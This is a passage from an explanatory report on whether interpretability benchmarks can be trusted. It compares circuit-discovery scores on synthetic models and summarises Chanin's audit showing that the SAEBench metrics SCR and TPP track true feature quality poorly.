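This doesn't establish that the CMD ranking is wrong. The known circuit belongs to a single synthetic model, and two unrelated rankings of six methods would agree or disagree at least this strongly 47% of the time. MIB's random control scored an AUROC of 0.44 instead of 0.5, so chance can apparently shift an AUROC by 0.06 on a circuit this small, and the top four methods are only 0.10 apart.

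Part of the disagreement also arises because the synthetic model performs IOI, while the mean CMD covers four tasks. Using only the four IOI columns raises tau to 0.60 and puts EAP-IG-activations first in both rankings. The two rankings still agree on only three of the six pairs among the top four methods.

A better test would compare CMD with AUROC on the synthetic model, so that both scores came from the same model and task. Mueller and colleagues report only AUROC for this model. Repeating the comparison on all 86 InterpBench models would show whether faithful circuits tend to be correct.

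Exact activation patching, which is not one of the six methods, has an even larger mismatch. On IOI for GPT-2, it has the best CMD of any method, 0.02, but the worst AUROC on the known circuit, 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its uneven results may come from running it on fewer examples to save time. An AUROC so far below 0.5 could also come from a systematic problem, such as true connections getting large negative scores.

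### SAEs trained on known features

SAEs have a larger testbed, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations from a list of known features without using a language model. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of the active features, about 34 on average, each multiplied by a random strength.

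Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active. The features' directions overlap slightly because there are far more features than dimensions.

Chanin used this testbed for the part of the SAEBench audit that concerns validity. The audit trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five architectures (standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) and seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 features, too few to learn all 16,384, because SAEs for real language models are probably also too small. Chanin measured their true quality in two ways:

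- **Direction.** Pair each SAE feature with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then average the similarity of the pairs. Similarity is the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions, so 1 is a perfect match.
- **Timing.** Treat each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best, and compute its F1 score, which is high only if the detector rarely misses the feature and rarely gives false alarms.

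Chanin then built artificial versions of three SAEBench evaluations and checked whether SAEs with better scores had better true quality. Chanin left out Autointerp and RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model. These are the rank correlations between the evaluation scores and the direction measure. The settings are the number of SAE features the evaluation uses, which is 1, 4 or 16 for sparse probing and 10, 100 or 500 for the other two.

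| Evaluation | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, on features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well but has trouble separating good SAEs. With 16 features, nearly all of the 35 SAEs had accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

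TPP with ten features is uncorrelated with the direction measure and negatively correlated (−0.69) with the timing measure. It tracks quality better on the rare features, which Chanin included as a control that should show no correlation. TPP therefore seems to reflect something other than how well an SAE has learned the features being tested.

SCR correlates positively with SAE quality when it uses ten features, but with 500, better SAEs tend to score lower. Even with ten features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions and activations.

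The 35 SAEs come from only five architectures, so they provide less evidence than 35 unrelated SAEs would. The correlations also mix differences between architectures with differences in sparsity, but a researcher comparing architectures at one level of sparsity needs only the differences between architectures.

### Scores that fall during training

The audit also looked for a warning sign in a real language model, where nobody knows the true features. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2 activations, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored each repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens. If training improves an SAE, a valid score should rise.

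| Evaluation and setting | Correlation with true direction (synthetic) | Trend during training (Gemma-2) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, 10 features | −0.03 | Rises for all four SAEs |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.60 | Falls for all four |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.65 | Falls for both BatchTopK SAEs |
| SCR, 500 features | −0.64 | Falls for all four |

Some of the falls are large. For the BatchTopK SAE with 50 active features, SCR with ten features fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, about twice the minimum reliable difference between two single scores.

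Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The case is strongest for SCR with many features, which fails both tests. The tests give conflicting results for TPP, because its score falls during training in the setting that tracks true quality and rises only in the one that doesn't. Still, no setting in the table passes both tests cleanly, which is a good reason to prefer another evaluation.

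A falling score is weaker evidence than it seems, because longer training might actually make some features worse. SAEs can develop *feature absorption*, in which a feature for words starting with S, for example, stops responding to some of those words because a more specific feature responds to them instead. The trends also exclude the first 100 million tokens, so they compare SAEs trained for longer with SAEs trained for less time, not with untrained ones.

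### The case for SCR and TPP

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted an earlier technique to create SCR and TPP, two scores that apply to any SAE. They argue that switching features off is a stricter test than steering with them. Steering can work through a few features even when many others carry the same concept, but switching features off removes the concept only if the researcher has found every feature that carries it.

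They present their main results with 20 features and say that trends are similar between 5 and 50. The audit partly supports the choice of 20. In Chanin's sweep of settings, SCR's correlation with true direction was still positive at 20 features but negative (−0.31) at 50.

Chanin co-wrote both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the criticism comes from inside the project, but the testbed is not independent of the critic. None of the other SAEBench authors appears to have published a reply to the audit as of December 2026.

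Researchers still use both scores. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) treats a higher SCR score as the sign of a better SAE. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) uses SCR and TPP to track how a model changes when it trains on its own output.

One well-known result depends partly on these scores. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page reports that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of eight metrics, and TPP and SCR are two of the five. An invalid score can still rank the right method first, and the conclusion may well hold without these two. Matryoshka SAEs also lead on RAVEL and feature absorption, and they had the best direction and timing scores on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data.

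### Whether synthetic results carry over to real models

A ranking that is valid on artificial data may not be on a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that their artificial data reproduce five patterns already seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations poorly but learn good features, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse, and ordinary classifiers detect concepts better than SAE features do.

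This evidence is partly circular as a test of whether SCR and TPP are valid, because the real-model evidence that Matryoshka SAEs learn good features comes from SAEBench metrics that include SCR and TPP. The classifier result doesn't have this problem. All five patterns were also known beforehand. Predicting a new pattern from the synthetic data and then finding it in a language model would be a more convincing test.

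Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate, or whether all of them are directions. These unknowns can affect the ranking. The researchers report that Matryoshka SAEs still lead in feature quality when the data change, but that the standard SAE had the best direction score when the strengths of active features varied more. If real features vary that much, the correct ranking by direction score is different.

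Chanin's conclusions about the evaluations also vary with the data. On three other versions of the synthetic data, SCR with ten features correlated with true direction at 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise, but each figure comes from five SAEs, and two unrelated rankings of five SAEs would have a correlation of at least 0.90 or at most −0.90 8% of the time. TPP looked much better on these versions, at 0.65 to 0.77, but those figures include three deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect one, which make agreement easier.

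The same objection applies to Gupta and colleagues' work on circuits. They checked that their models' weights resemble those of normally trained transformers, and that ACDC, a circuit discovery method, behaves similarly on both. But their models are tiny and perform one task each. The models also have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained so thoroughly. This could handicap methods that rely on gradients, including all six in MIB's running comparison.

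Both teams defend their testbeds as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on an easy, artificial problem is unlikely to succeed on a real one. The argument is reasonable if the failure doesn't come from a quirk of the testbed, such as those small gradients. But it gives no reason to think that a method that succeeds on the testbed will also work on a language model, so a synthetic result is better for casting doubt on a ranking than for confirming one.

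### What to check when nobody knows the answer

Most interpretability rankings are made on models with no known circuit or feature list. Narrow rank intervals and a high tau between reruns can't show that such a ranking is valid, though the same statistics can be used in other ways to show that it is invalid.

When reruns disagree, the ceiling from the start of this section can be applied without ground truth. In the audit's Matryoshka panel, the top variant by SCR with ten features was different for each of the three training seeds. Only one variant can be the best, so at least two of the three rankings have the wrong variant first.

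Disagreement between settings that shouldn't matter can show that a ranking is wrong. SCR correlates with true direction at 0.65 with ten features and −0.64 with 500. The correlation between two such rankings can be no higher than about 0.17, so comparing them would have revealed a problem even without the true features. A report can include the rank correlation between the lowest and highest reasonable settings of its score.

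Researchers may not know which of two good SAEs is better, but they can create a comparison with a known winner by pairing a good SAE with a deliberately bad one. Chanin made two bad versions of a public SAE for Gemma-2. One kept the part that detects features but shuffled the directions the SAE uses to rebuild the activations. The other had random weights and the same sparsity as the original.

| Evaluation | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
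|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The audit found sae-probes to be the most reliable evaluation overall, but sae-probes gives the shuffled SAE a full score because it doesn't use the directions. It therefore can't support a claim about steering, which depends on them. SCR, which the audit rejects, detects the damage easily. TPP's score drops, as it should, but with three runs per SAE the drop isn't statistically significant.

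For a circuit benchmark, the equivalent would be to replace a growing share of a good circuit's connections with random ones and check that the score gets steadily worse. The result to report is how often the less damaged circuit gets the better score.

**Disagreement between different kinds of score.** If two scores are both supposed to measure quality but rank the methods in opposite orders, at least one is measuring something else. The evaluations' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across the audit's four very different SAEs, but 0.08 across the four similar Matryoshka variants, partly because noise lowers agreement. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the scores can all be insensitive to the same flaw. For example, sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp would all score the SAE with shuffled directions as well as the original.
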